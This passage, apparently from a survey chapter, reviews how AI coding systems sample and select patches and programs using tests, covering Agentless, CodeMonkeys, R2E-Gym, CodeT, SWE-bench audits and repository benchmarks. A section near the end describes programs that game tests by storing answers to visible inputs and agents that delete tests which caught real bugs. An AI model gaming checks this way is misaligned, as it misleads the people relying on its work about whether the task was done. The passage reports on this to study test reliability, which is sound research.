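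Unlike a word problem, a repository comes with a large set of tests for its existing features. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines these tests with new ones that a model writes. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps, and GPT-4o produces the result of each step but doesn't decide what to do next.

GPT-4o first picks suspicious files from the repository's file tree, then classes and functions from a list of their headings, and finally the places to edit. This narrows about 3,400 lines of code to around 200. The system samples four different sets of edit locations and generates ten patches for each, or 40 per issue.

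It helps to sample the edit locations as well as the patches. Agentless solved 88 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite with 40 patches from a single set of locations, and 96 with ten patches from each of four sets. PlanSearch made a similar gain by varying the idea before the code, and in repository repair the choice of where to edit is a large part of the plan.

The system then selects a patch in three stages:

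1. It runs the repository's existing tests on the original code and notes which ones pass. GPT-4o removes any that a correct fix might legitimately break. The rest serve as regression tests, which check that old features still work, and the system keeps the patches that fail the fewest of them.
2. GPT-4o writes up to 40 reproduction tests, which are meant to fail before the fix and pass after it. The system discards those that don't reproduce the problem on the original code, and uses the most common of the others to filter the patches. If no patch passes, it ignores this test.
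3. It removes differences in spacing and comments from the remaining patches and submits the most common one.

One reproduction test is for sqlfluff, a program that checks the style of database queries. The test runs sqlfluff on a query that uses the functions IFNULL and NVL, and expects two warnings, "Use 'COALESCE' instead of 'IFNULL'" and the same for NVL. It reports the issue as resolved only if both messages match exactly, so a patch that worded the warnings differently would fail even if it found the same faults.

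Voting alone solved 25.7% of the issues. Adding the regression tests raised this to 27.0%, and adding the reproduction tests raised it to 32.0%. For 42.0% of the issues, at least one of the 40 patches was correct. The reproduction tests helped much more than the regression tests, probably because most patches that fail to fix a bug don't break anything else.

Yet most of the new tests were wrong. For 213 issues, Agentless found a test that seemed to reproduce the problem, but when Xia and colleagues ran these tests on the developers' own fixes, only 94 passed. A wrong test is dangerous when an incorrect patch passes it and the correct ones fail. If every patch fails, the system ignores the test, so it does little harm. Two years later, *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) calls writing reproduction tests an open challenge,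 and its system can revise a test that appears to be at fault.

Choosing the regression tests also involves guesswork. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that a model choosing them by judgement may include irrelevant tests that reject a correct patch, or omit the one that would have caught a new fault. The survey describes Agentless as rejecting any patch that breaks a selected test, but Agentless keeps the patches with the fewest failures. An irrelevant test therefore does no harm if every patch fails it, but it can still eliminate a correct patch if only some patches fail it. The 2026 system avoids part of this problem by choosing tests based on which code they run.

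Agentless is also evidence of how much planning these repairs require. SWE-agent, in which GPT-4o chooses each step, solved 18.3% of the same issues at $2.53 each, while Agentless solved 32.0% at $0.70 each with the same model. Agentless solved 80 issues (26.7%) with just one patch for each of the four sets of locations, so the 40 samples explain only part of its lead. Xia and colleagues had done the general planning when they designed the sequence of steps. But the best commercial agents solved more issues than Agentless. Their lead was clearest on issues that gave no hint of where the fault was, where it helps to choose each search after seeing the results of the last one.

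### Revision within each attempt: CodeMonkeys

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *CodeMonkeys*, designed a system around repeated sampling. A small model reads every Python file outside the test directories, on average 2.94 million tokens per issue, and notes which ones are relevant. It does this once per issue, and all later attempts share the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes ten attempts. In each one, it writes a test script and then a patch, and it can revise both for up to eight rounds after seeing the results of running the script.

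The model revises both the reproduction script and the patch because either can be wrong. A script that always reports an error correctly fails on the old code, but it also fails on a correct patch. The model therefore checks that its script fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

To select a patch, the system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three that pass the most scripts. Claude then compares these three. It can write more tests designed to make them behave differently, and it sees the results before choosing one. Asking the model to choose among all ten patches without the first filter worked worse than counting passed tests.

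On SWE-bench Verified, a random choice among the ten patches would have solved 45.8% of the issues. The system solved 57.4%, and its coverage was 69.8%, so selection achieved about half of the possible gain over random choice. The whole run cost $2,292, or $4.58 per issue. Based on the published breakdown, reading the repository cost about $0.71 per issue, each attempt $0.36 and selection $0.26. A single attempt without selection would have cost about $1.07 per issue, so the full system cost a little over four times as much and solved an extra 11.6 percentage points of the issues.

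Ehrlich and colleagues also varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds within each attempt. After the first few of each, settings that cost the same had similar coverage. However, running several attempts requires selecting among their patches, which a single long attempt avoids. A fresh attempt can help when the model has wrongly approved its own patch and stopped, whereas allowing more rounds cannot.

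In a second experiment, the researchers applied their selection method to five patches per issue, one from CodeMonkeys and one from each of the four best systems on the public leaderboard. Coverage rose to 80.8%, which suggests that different systems fail on different issues. The selected patches solved 66.2%, compared with 60.9% for a random choice and 62.8% for the best single system. Selection achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain over a random choice. The five patches were the final choices of good systems, so the wrong ones were probably harder to recognise.

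### Trained verifiers: R2E-Gym

Instead of asking a general model to compare patches, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, trained two verifiers. One is an agent that studies a repository's tests and writes ten new ones for the issue. The other is a model that reads the whole record of an attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and predicts YES or NO for whether the patch is correct. Its score is

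P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

They drew 26 patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified from a model with 32 billion parameters. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the issues, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4%. Choosing a patch by tests solved 43.7%, and choosing with the YES-or-NO model solved 42.8%. Both verifiers soon stopped improving as the number of patches grew, for different reasons.

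For most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests gave different results for the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches, which left many ties. In a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The model never had a problem with ties, but it paid too much attention to what the agent had written about its own work. When Jain and colleagues trained a version that saw only the patch, its score fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, although the patch alone determines whether the fix is correct. In one wrong attempt that the model approved, the passages with the most influence were the agent's claims that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked. (They measured influence by attention weights, which are an imperfect guide to what determines a model's output.)

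Combining the two verifiers raised the result to 51.0%. The system considers only the patches that the model ranks highest, and gives each of them the score

number of tests passed + the model's score.

The model's score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties between patches that pass the same number of tests. A patch that passes eight tests and has a model score of 0.3 gets 8.3, which beats the 7.9 of a patch that passes seven and has a model score of 0.9. Limiting the choice to the patches the model scores highest also reduces the damage from toxic tests. Existing regression tests together with the model reached 47.4%, and the new tests accounted for the rest of the final score.

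Writing more tests was sometimes a better use of computation than writing more patches. Going from 16 patches to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the test-writing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost less.

| System | Candidates per issue | One attempt or random choice | Selected | Coverage | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless (Lite) | 40 | – | 32.0% | 42.0% | – |
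| CodeMonkeys (Verified) | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| Five leaderboard systems (Verified) | 5 | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 27% |
| R2E-Gym (Verified) | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |

### Laboratories' results and newer verifiers

Companies have reported results with several attempts for their own models, usually in less detail. Jain and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 62.3% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 70.3% under the label "Best@Any". The number of attempts and the selection rule are unclear from the label. If it means coverage, the eight-point gain is an upper limit on what a user could have gained, but a user could have had the full gain if a selector chose the patches without the hidden tests.

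A better model can make such a gain unnecessary. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reportedly scored 71.7%, which Ehrlich and colleagues treat as the result of a single attempt. That is slightly more than CodeMonkeys would have scored with ten attempts and perfect selection.

More attempts still helped in 2026. *SWE-World* (2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when a verifier chose among eight. The seven extra attempts added an average of 1.9 percentage points each, compared with 0.7 for R2E-Gym's 25 extra attempts, though early attempts naturally add more than later ones. Eight attempts use about eight times as much computation as one, not counting the verifier.

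The verifier in *SWE-World* writes a report of which tests it expects to pass, without running any, and bases its judgement on that report. With the same eight attempts, R2E-Gym's YES-or-NO model reached 59.4%, and another older verifier reached 59.6%. Writing out the expected results seems to make the judgement more reliable, although R2E-Gym's verifier was trained on a different agent's attempts, which may have put it at a disadvantage. GenCluster's tournament also used a model to predict correctness from the code, but that model compared two programs at a time.

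Other researchers have tried to make better use of each attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) raised the limit on the number of steps an agent can take, which gave the agent time to explore the repository and write more tests. The paper's best model reached 61.4%. Some earlier systems saved computation by abandoning attempts that a model judged unpromising. *SWE-Replay* (2026) argues that such judgements are often overconfident, and reuses selected parts of earlier attempts without relying on those judgements.

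### The audits

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers stop using the benchmark, which OpenAI had released 18 months earlier. The benchmark's tasks come from public projects, so the issues and their fixes can end up in training data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that three leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the fixes.

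OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the tests for all the other tasks are sound.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes it as a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. According to OpenAI, the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

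If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests may accept wrong patches, or the model may have guessed or memorized details missing from the issue.

Such details particularly affect sampling. Xia and colleagues found that 10% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite lacked necessary information, such as the exact name of a new function or the wording of an error message. A system that draws 250 patches has 250 chances to guess the name. A correct guess raises coverage even though the model is no better at repairing code, and no selector could recognise the lucky patch without seeing the hidden tests. Part of the gap between coverage and selected scores may therefore come from the benchmark rather than weak selection. Memorised fixes instead raise the score of the first attempt, which leaves less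 for further attempts to add.

The percentages are thus unreliable measures of how many real bugs a system can fix. Comparisons between selection methods are more trustworthy when the methods choose from the same patches and are scored on the same hidden tests. Faulty tests alone are unlikely to have produced R2E-Gym's rise from about 43% with either verifier alone to 51% with both. The ranking of systems also changed little when Xia and colleagues removed 51 problematic issues from SWE-bench Lite. Agentless went from 32.0% to 33.7% and stayed in ninth place.

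## Experiments with imperfect tests: how a weak filter limits the method

The SWE-bench audits found many tests that reject correct patches. Tests that accept wrong programs limit sampling differently, because a larger batch of candidates increases the number of correct programs and the number of wrong programs that pass in the same proportion.

### The share of survivors that are correct

Suppose that a share p of a model's candidates for some problem is correct. The tests accept every correct program, and they also accept wrong programs at a rate f. Out of N candidates, about Np are correct and pass, while about N(1 − p)f are wrong and pass. A program drawn at random from the survivors is therefore correct with probability

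p / (p + (1 − p)f).

N has cancelled out, so generating more programs doesn't change this probability.

If 1% of 10,000 candidates are correct (p = 1%), there are 100 correct programs and 9,900 wrong ones. If the tests pass every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones (f = 1%), 99 wrong programs survive, and a randomly chosen survivor is correct 50.3% of the time. If f is 0.01%, only about one wrong program survives, and a randomly chosen survivor is correct 99.0% of the time.

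More samples raise the chance that something passes. With f at 1%, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the chance that at least one is correct from 63% to almost 100%. But the chance of submitting a correct program rises only from 44% to 50%, and further samples don't increase it.

| Share of candidates that are correct (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
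| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% |

A program that passes the tests is more likely right than wrong only if f, the fraction of incorrect programs the tests accept, is less than roughly p, the fraction of candidates that are correct. Weak tests do the most harm on hard problems, the ones people use massive sampling for, because p falls with difficulty while f need not. If one candidate in 10,000 is correct, tests that accept one incorrect program in 100 leave about a hundred incorrect programs for each correct one.

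The formula assumes a random choice among the programs that pass the tests. Clustering or a judge can choose better by using information that the tests don't provide. If the tests accept only a share a of the correct programs, ap replaces p in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator, which lowers the chance of choosing a correct program. With p and f both at 1%, rejecting half of the correct programs lowers that chance from 50% to 34%.

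### AlphaCode's audit of test sets

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" checked how often wrong programs had passed all the tests in three datasets. For each dataset, it took 50 problems that its 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and examined one accepted program per problem by hand.

| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
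|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | – |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The researchers call these figures false positive rates, but they are the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is different from f. Even fairly strict tests can produce a high figure. With p = 1%, an f of only 1.5% makes 60% of the survivors wrong.

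To improve CodeContests, the researchers changed existing test inputs at random, for example by increasing a number or swapping two characters. They ran 30 correct human programs on each new input and kept it if all 30 gave the same output. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests. These steps cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4% (two programs out of 50). Another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow.

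This method needs programs that are already known to be correct. A new problem has none, unlike old contest problems, which have hundreds.

### Weak models with unlimited attempts

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether a weak model can match a strong one by trying again until a program passes. They used HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems, both of which have extended versions with many more tests. Programs that passed the original tests were accepted, and the extended tests were then used to check whether they were correct. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from each of several models, including GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Cohere's Command family.

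With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy is the share of its accepted programs, those that pass the tests, that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that this share rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. For many of the weaker models, the share was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt and no filter, so these models could never match GPT-4o by resampling. The effect came largely from coding problems that had poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong.

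The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The formula gives a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Even if the same share of each model's wrong programs passes the tests (f = 10%), a model with p = 50% has a ceiling of 90.9%, while one with p = 10% has a ceiling of 52.6%. The comparison between models doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

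Some of the errors were ordinary. One problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also converted each of them to a whole number. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted a list of number words but lost the duplicates.

Stroebl and colleagues also examined the programs' readability. They asked the models to follow rules on naming, comments and line length, then compared the correct and incorrect programs among those accepted. For every model, the incorrect programs broke each rule more often. The researchers suspect that the incorrect programs are also less simple and less modular, but these qualities are harder to measure automatically.

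### When a wrong program has a cost

A wrong program brings only a small penalty in a contest, but in software that people use, it can do more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues therefore simulated a system that stops at the first program to pass the tests, or gives up after K attempts. They assumed that computation is free, and that a correct program earns 1, a wrong one loses some multiple of that, and giving up earns 0.

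An appendix describes a simple model of this process, with values taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of the problems as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of the wrong programs. Each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the chance of a correct program falls as follows.

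| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance of a correct program | Chance of a wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is twice the reward, it should stop after one. If the penalty is ten times the reward, it should make no attempts.

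The simulations with real samples gave similar results. When the penalty for an error was four times the reward for a success, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With smaller penalties, the best limit varied more. False positives accumulated much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

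These numbers are tiny beside AlphaCode's million samples, but AlphaCode had little to lose from a wrong answer.

### CodeT: tests from the same model

Stroebl and colleagues used tests that people had written, which most new programming tasks lack. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had Codex write the tests as well as the programs. Given only the description of a function, the model completes lines that state what the function should return for a particular input. Many of these tests are wrong, so CodeT doesn't trust any single one. It runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group then receives the score

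number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass.

Suppose the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, and their group scores 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program behaves like it, so it scores 4. CodeT submits one of the first two.

With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest model tested, the results were as follows.

| Problems | One sample | CodeT's choice | Coverage | Share of the possible gain |
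|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (100 samples) | 47.0% | 65.8% | 92.1% | 42% |
| MBPP (100) | 58.1% | 67.7% | 84.5% | 36% |
| APPS, introductory (50) | 27.2% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 23% |
| APPS, interview (50) | 5.1% | 8.1% | 23.0% | 17% |
| APPS, competition (50) | 1.8% | 2.2% | 12.1% | 4% |
| CodeContests (1,000) | 0.7% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 11% |

CodeT recovered about two-fifths of the possible gain on HumanEval but very little on contest problems. When a model rarely solves a problem correctly, the tests it writes for that problem are likely to be wrong too.

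CodeT assumes that wrong programs seldom agree. In one HumanEval problem, the direction of a sort depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)", meaning the first number plus the last. Four programs summed the whole list, three correctly added only the two end values, and CodeT chose the larger, wrong group. Agreement can also compensate for bad tests. On another problem, 30 programs that misunderstood a boundary condition passed 226 tests, while 61 correct programs passed only 218, but CodeT chose the correct programs because there were more of them.

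Better tests improved results even when the programs stayed the same. Running weaker models' programs against tests written by code-davinci-002, instead of the models' own tests, raised the share of problems solved with one submission by 1.8 to 15.9 percentage points.

Researchers still build on this method. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses CodeT as a baseline, but limits it to 100 tests per problem on LiveCodeBench instead of 500, because generating tests for long problems takes a lot of compute.

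Agreement among programs can also help a system decide when to return nothing, which was the best policy in the simulations where errors carried a heavy penalty. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) group programs by their outputs on generated tests, and one version of their system declines the task if no group is large enough. Invalid inputs can make correct programs seem to disagree. If a test asks for a Fibonacci number at a negative position, for example, one correct program may report an error, another may return 0 and a third may never finish. The system therefore removes tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely. On average, its decisions to decline were 26.5 percentage points more precise than those of the best competing method. However, if most of the programs share the same mistake, they form a large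 group and the system doesn't decline the task.

### Revising and selecting with self-written tests

A model can also use its own tests to revise a program. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) compared this with revision based on given tests. In each of ten rounds, the model saw summaries of earlier test results and wrote a new program. When it used its own tests, it also wrote new ones each round. The results for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B were as follows.

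| Tasks | First round | After ten rounds, own tests | After ten rounds, given tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBenchHard (programs that use external libraries) | 33.4% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Qiskit (quantum programming) | 53.0% | 56.2% | 72.3% |
| LeetCode (puzzles with examples) | 24.7% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

Feedback from the given tests helped greatly in all three cases. The model's own tests did not help on the first set and helped slightly on the second, but on the LeetCode puzzles they worked as well as the given ones. Those puzzles usually include example inputs and outputs, which the model can copy into its tests. The given tests were also used to grade the final programs, so the scores in the right-hand column would include any incorrect program that passed them.

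Menet and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on how far the model's programs fall short of the ideal. Averaged over T rounds, the expected shortfall is at most

β√(Γ/T) + Δ.

Γ is the model's total uncertainty about what the tests will show, and β depends on how many different answers are possible. The first term shrinks as the model runs code and learns, for example, how a library behaves. Δ is the loss from an ambiguous task description, and running self-written tests cannot remove it. The researchers estimate Δ as the gap between the two right-hand columns, which is 30.7 points, 16.1 points and about zero.

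The proof assumes the model chooses each program with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far, which the researchers call a stylised account. Their measured Δ also includes more than ambiguity. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests on any of the three sets, including the puzzles with examples. Both models' programs passed the official tests much more often than the models' own tests, so their own tests must have rejected many correct programs.

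The best evidence in favour of self-written tests comes from the same paper's experiment with selection. Qwen3-235B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each Qiskit task, and the system kept the program that passed the largest average share of the tests. This raised the solve rate from 52.7% for a random choice to 63.2%. At least one of the ten programs was correct on 67.8% of the tasks, so selection achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice. Selection also raised gpt-oss-120b's solve rate on these tasks from 42.0% to 54.1%, even though revision with its own tests had not helped.

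A likely reason is that selection averages over ten sets of tests, so one bad test has little influence, whereas in revision a bad test can lead the model to break a correct program. Requiring a program to pass every test in a set gives a single error more weight, and with that rule gpt-oss-120b reached only 48.5%. Agentless had also improved by using self-written tests to choose among patches.

Revision solved 72.1% of the LeetCode puzzles, while ten independent samples covered only 28.6%. Selection also takes a lot of computation, because every program has to run on every set of tests. Ten times as many programs and ten times as many sets of tests mean a hundred times as many runs. On a version of the Qiskit tasks with added examples, generating the programs and tests took 12 hours and 42 minutes, and running them against each other took 21 hours and 32 minutes.

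### Predicting the results without running the program

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), Maimon, Yoran and colleagues had a model predict the output of candidate programs instead of running them. They recorded the execution of about 30 million Python functions line by line, had another model describe the records in ordinary language, and trained models on the descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct predictions of a program's output. For a contest problem, the model predicts each candidate's output on the example inputs, and the system submits the candidate whose predicted outputs match the most example outputs.

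After this training, Meta's code model CWM correctly predicted the output of its own programs on CodeContests problems 80.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% for the published version. Selecting programs by these predictions solved several percentage points more problems than submitting a single sample (the paper gives gains of up to 5.5 points in one place and 2 to 8 in another). Running the examples was only a little better. The method would be most useful where a run takes hours, but so far the researchers have tried it only on single-file contest programs. It also struggles with heavy arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

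The predictions replace the execution of the tests, but the correct outputs still come from the problem statement, so even perfect predictions would accept every wrong program that passes the examples. Filtering on the examples is still worthwhile for reasoning models, which often fail tests they have seen. Only 56.3% of Qwen3-32B's programs for the CodeContests problems passed the examples in its prompt.

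### Programs that pass without doing the task

Maimon and colleagues also let CWM revise its programs, using the predicted results on the examples as feedback. The share of programs that passed the examples rose from 66.7% to 82.5%, but the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 57.8% to 63.2%. Two-thirds of the improvement on the examples did not carry over to the hidden tests. The figures don't show how many of the programs that passed only the examples were written to suit them, and many may just contain mistakes that the examples miss.

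A program can also pass tests without attempting the task. The simplest such program prints "YES" for every input. To stop programs like this from passing, AlphaCode's researchers kept only evaluation problems whose tests included at least two different expected outputs. A more elaborate program checks for the known test inputs and returns stored answers.

Strict selection favours programs that return stored answers to the visible tests. Suppose that for a hard problem, one candidate in 10,000 is correct, one in 1,000 returns stored answers, and one in 20 is a genuine attempt that passes half of the visible tests. A filter that requires half of the tests passes all three kinds, and about 2% of the survivors return stored answers. A filter that requires every test removes the genuine attempts, so ten out of every eleven survivors return stored answers. Adding more visible tests doesn't change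 this, because a program that stores ten answers can also store a hundred. Harder problems make correct programs rarer without making answers harder to store.

Independent sampling leaves the ratio of ten to one unchanged, but revision can make it worse. A report of a failed test usually contains the input and the expected output, which is all the model needs to add a special case, whereas a general fix requires finding out why the program was wrong. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever passed, so in this example ten of every eleven rewards would teach the model to store answers. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect tests may learn to exploit the tests instead of solving the task.

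A model that can edit the tests can also pass by removing one that has found a real bug. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), the model writes tests first and may revise both the tests and the code after a failure. Revising the tests is sensible when many self-written tests are wrong, and the system partly counters the risk by suggesting that the model strengthen the tests whenever the code passes.

Fresh inputs that the model has never seen defeat stored answers, provided that someone can supply the correct outputs for them.

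## Writing a whole repository from scratch: RepoZero and similar benchmarks

An agent that writes a repository from scratch has to choose the files, the data formats and the functions that the files call in one another, whereas a SWE-bench patch fits into an existing design. A bad choice may cause no trouble until much later. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Cross-Attempt State Optimization for Repository-Level Code Generation*, give the example of a command-line tool that hides text in images. If the encoding module saves its result as a JPEG, the compression destroys the hidden message, and no decoding module can recover it. The encoder runs without an error, so the mistake appears only when someone tests the two modules together.

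Even then, a failed test shows only that the message was lost, so an agent may spend a long time repairing the decoder when the fault is in the encoder. Drawing more samples helps less than with single functions, because the good parts of different attempts rarely fit together. One attempt's encoder and another's decoder may expect different image formats or take different arguments.

Each attempt also takes much longer than writing a contest program. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 existing programs, with up to six hours for each. One attempt cost $3.81 on average with Claude Opus 4.7 and $27.09 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

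### RepoZero

If a program already exists, anyone can obtain the correct output for a new input by running it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RepoZero*, built a benchmark on this idea at Peking University and Baidu. The agent has to reproduce the behaviour of an existing library in another programming language. There are 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. The researchers built them as follows:

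1. They chose open-source repositories that always give the same output for the same input and that are too complex to reproduce in a single file.
2. A language model wrote test files, each of which makes between 1 and 20 calls to the repository's functions. Each test file became one task.
3. A model wrote 60 test cases per file. The researchers ran each case 20 times on the source repository and dropped it if it ever crashed or gave varying output. They also dropped tasks with fewer than ten valid cases.

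The agent receives a description of the functions and four of the test cases with their outputs. It may not import external packages or call the original library. The program passes only if its output on the hidden cases matches the source repository's character for character. A task can be much smaller than the library it comes from, since the tests make at most 20 calls.

Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models, none from OpenAI or Google, with two agent frameworks, Mini-SWE-Agent and the more basic OpenHands-bash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, solving 54.7% of the Python-to-JavaScript tasks and 47.6% of the C-to-Rust tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent. The framework made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek V3.1, for example, solved 43.8% of the JavaScript tasks with Mini-SWE-Agent but only 26.1% with OpenHands-bash.

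Few of the failed attempts that the researchers analysed crashed. Many more produced wrong output, and about 40% of the code that ran failed to match the source repository. Some programs failed even the four examples in the prompt, which the researchers attribute to agents losing track of requirements during long sessions. A filter like AlphaCode's would have caught these programs before submission.

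### Testing against the original program

Zhang and colleagues also tried a workflow they call Agentic Code-Test Evolution, using DeepSeek V3.1 on the JavaScript tasks. A coding agent writes the repository, and a testing agent then makes up new test cases and runs the source repository to get the correct outputs. If the new program fails any of these tests, the coding agent receives the errors and revises its code.

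| Rounds of testing and revision | OpenHands-bash | Mini-SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.1% | 43.8% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 52.1% |

Two rounds of revision raised the score by 16.8 points with OpenHands-bash, the weaker framework, and by 8.3 points with Mini-SWE-Agent, the stronger one. On the hardest tasks, the OpenHands-bash score doubled from 18.1% to 37.1%. OpenHands-bash with two rounds of revision did about as well as Mini-SWE-Agent with none, so part of the gain may come from testing that a better framework already encourages.

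The experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra computation. A fairer comparison would also generate three independent repositories per task, run them on the same new tests and keep the best one.

Most software projects cannot copy this workflow, because self-written tests often specify the wrong output. In RepoZero, the source repository supplies a correct output for every valid input the testing agent tries. Ports and replacements for old systems have the same advantage, but for a new program, somebody first has to decide what the correct output is.

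### Larger programs and longer sequences of changes

Other benchmarks differ in how much of the design they give the agent. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) asks for a complete Python library from a written specification averaging 18,800 tokens. The specification lists the expected directory structure and describes the functions that the tests call, so the agent receives much of the decomposition in advance, although the paper describes the task as designing an architecture from an empty workspace. *FeatureBench* (2026) also specifies the interface, whether the agent adds a feature to an existing repository or builds it from scratch.

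ProgramBench gives the agent only the compiled program and its documentation. The agent can run the program to see how it behaves, but it has to choose the language, the files and the data structures itself. In *SWE-EVO* (2025), the agent starts from an existing project and makes changes that may combine several pull requests. Each task has an average of 793 regression tests. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a small program and then extends it several times as new requirements arrive.

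| Benchmark | Size of a task | High score | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 300 to 120,000 lines | 75.3% of tests on average (Claude Opus 5) | Broken imports, mismatched interfaces, stopping early |
| ProgramBench | Median of 8,635 lines | At least 95% of tests on 3% of programs (Claude Opus 4.7) | Low scores on complex systems such as FFmpeg |
| SWE-EVO | Changes to 21 files on average | 21% of tasks (GPT-5) | – |
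| SlopCodeBench | 3 to 8 stages | 14.8% of stages (GPT-5.5) | New features work but earlier ones fail |

The SWE-EVO score comes from *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which contrasts it with the 65% that the same model and framework scored on SWE-bench Verified. The models in the table differ in age, so their scores can't be used to rank the benchmarks by difficulty.

Scores on NL2Repo-Bench have risen quickly. In December 2025, the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports 75.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 56.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the conditions may have differed. A library that passes most of its tests can still be unusable. The best agent of 2025 passed every test for only 3 of the 104 libraries, and no model did so for more than five.

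Many of those failures came from the connections between files. A package could contain correct functions and still fail because a file was missing or one module could not import another. Ding and colleagues changed how the tests ran so that a few import errors would not reduce a whole repository's score to zero.

Letting the agent see all the tests while it worked raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of complete libraries from 3 to 18. Almost all of the new successes were libraries under 4,000 lines, where the number rose from 2 to 16 out of 72. Among the 32 larger libraries, it rose from one to two. The final tests are the best possible verifier, yet the agent still passed only 35.6% of them on the larger libraries. Detecting errors was evidently not the main difficulty there, at least for a model of that generation.

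No model in Yang and colleagues' experiments passed every test for any of the 200 programs. The models tended to put a whole program into one file with long functions, whereas the original developers had used many files. Using one file avoids broken imports, and tests of the program's behaviour cannot detect this difference in structure.

### Repeated attempts at a whole repository

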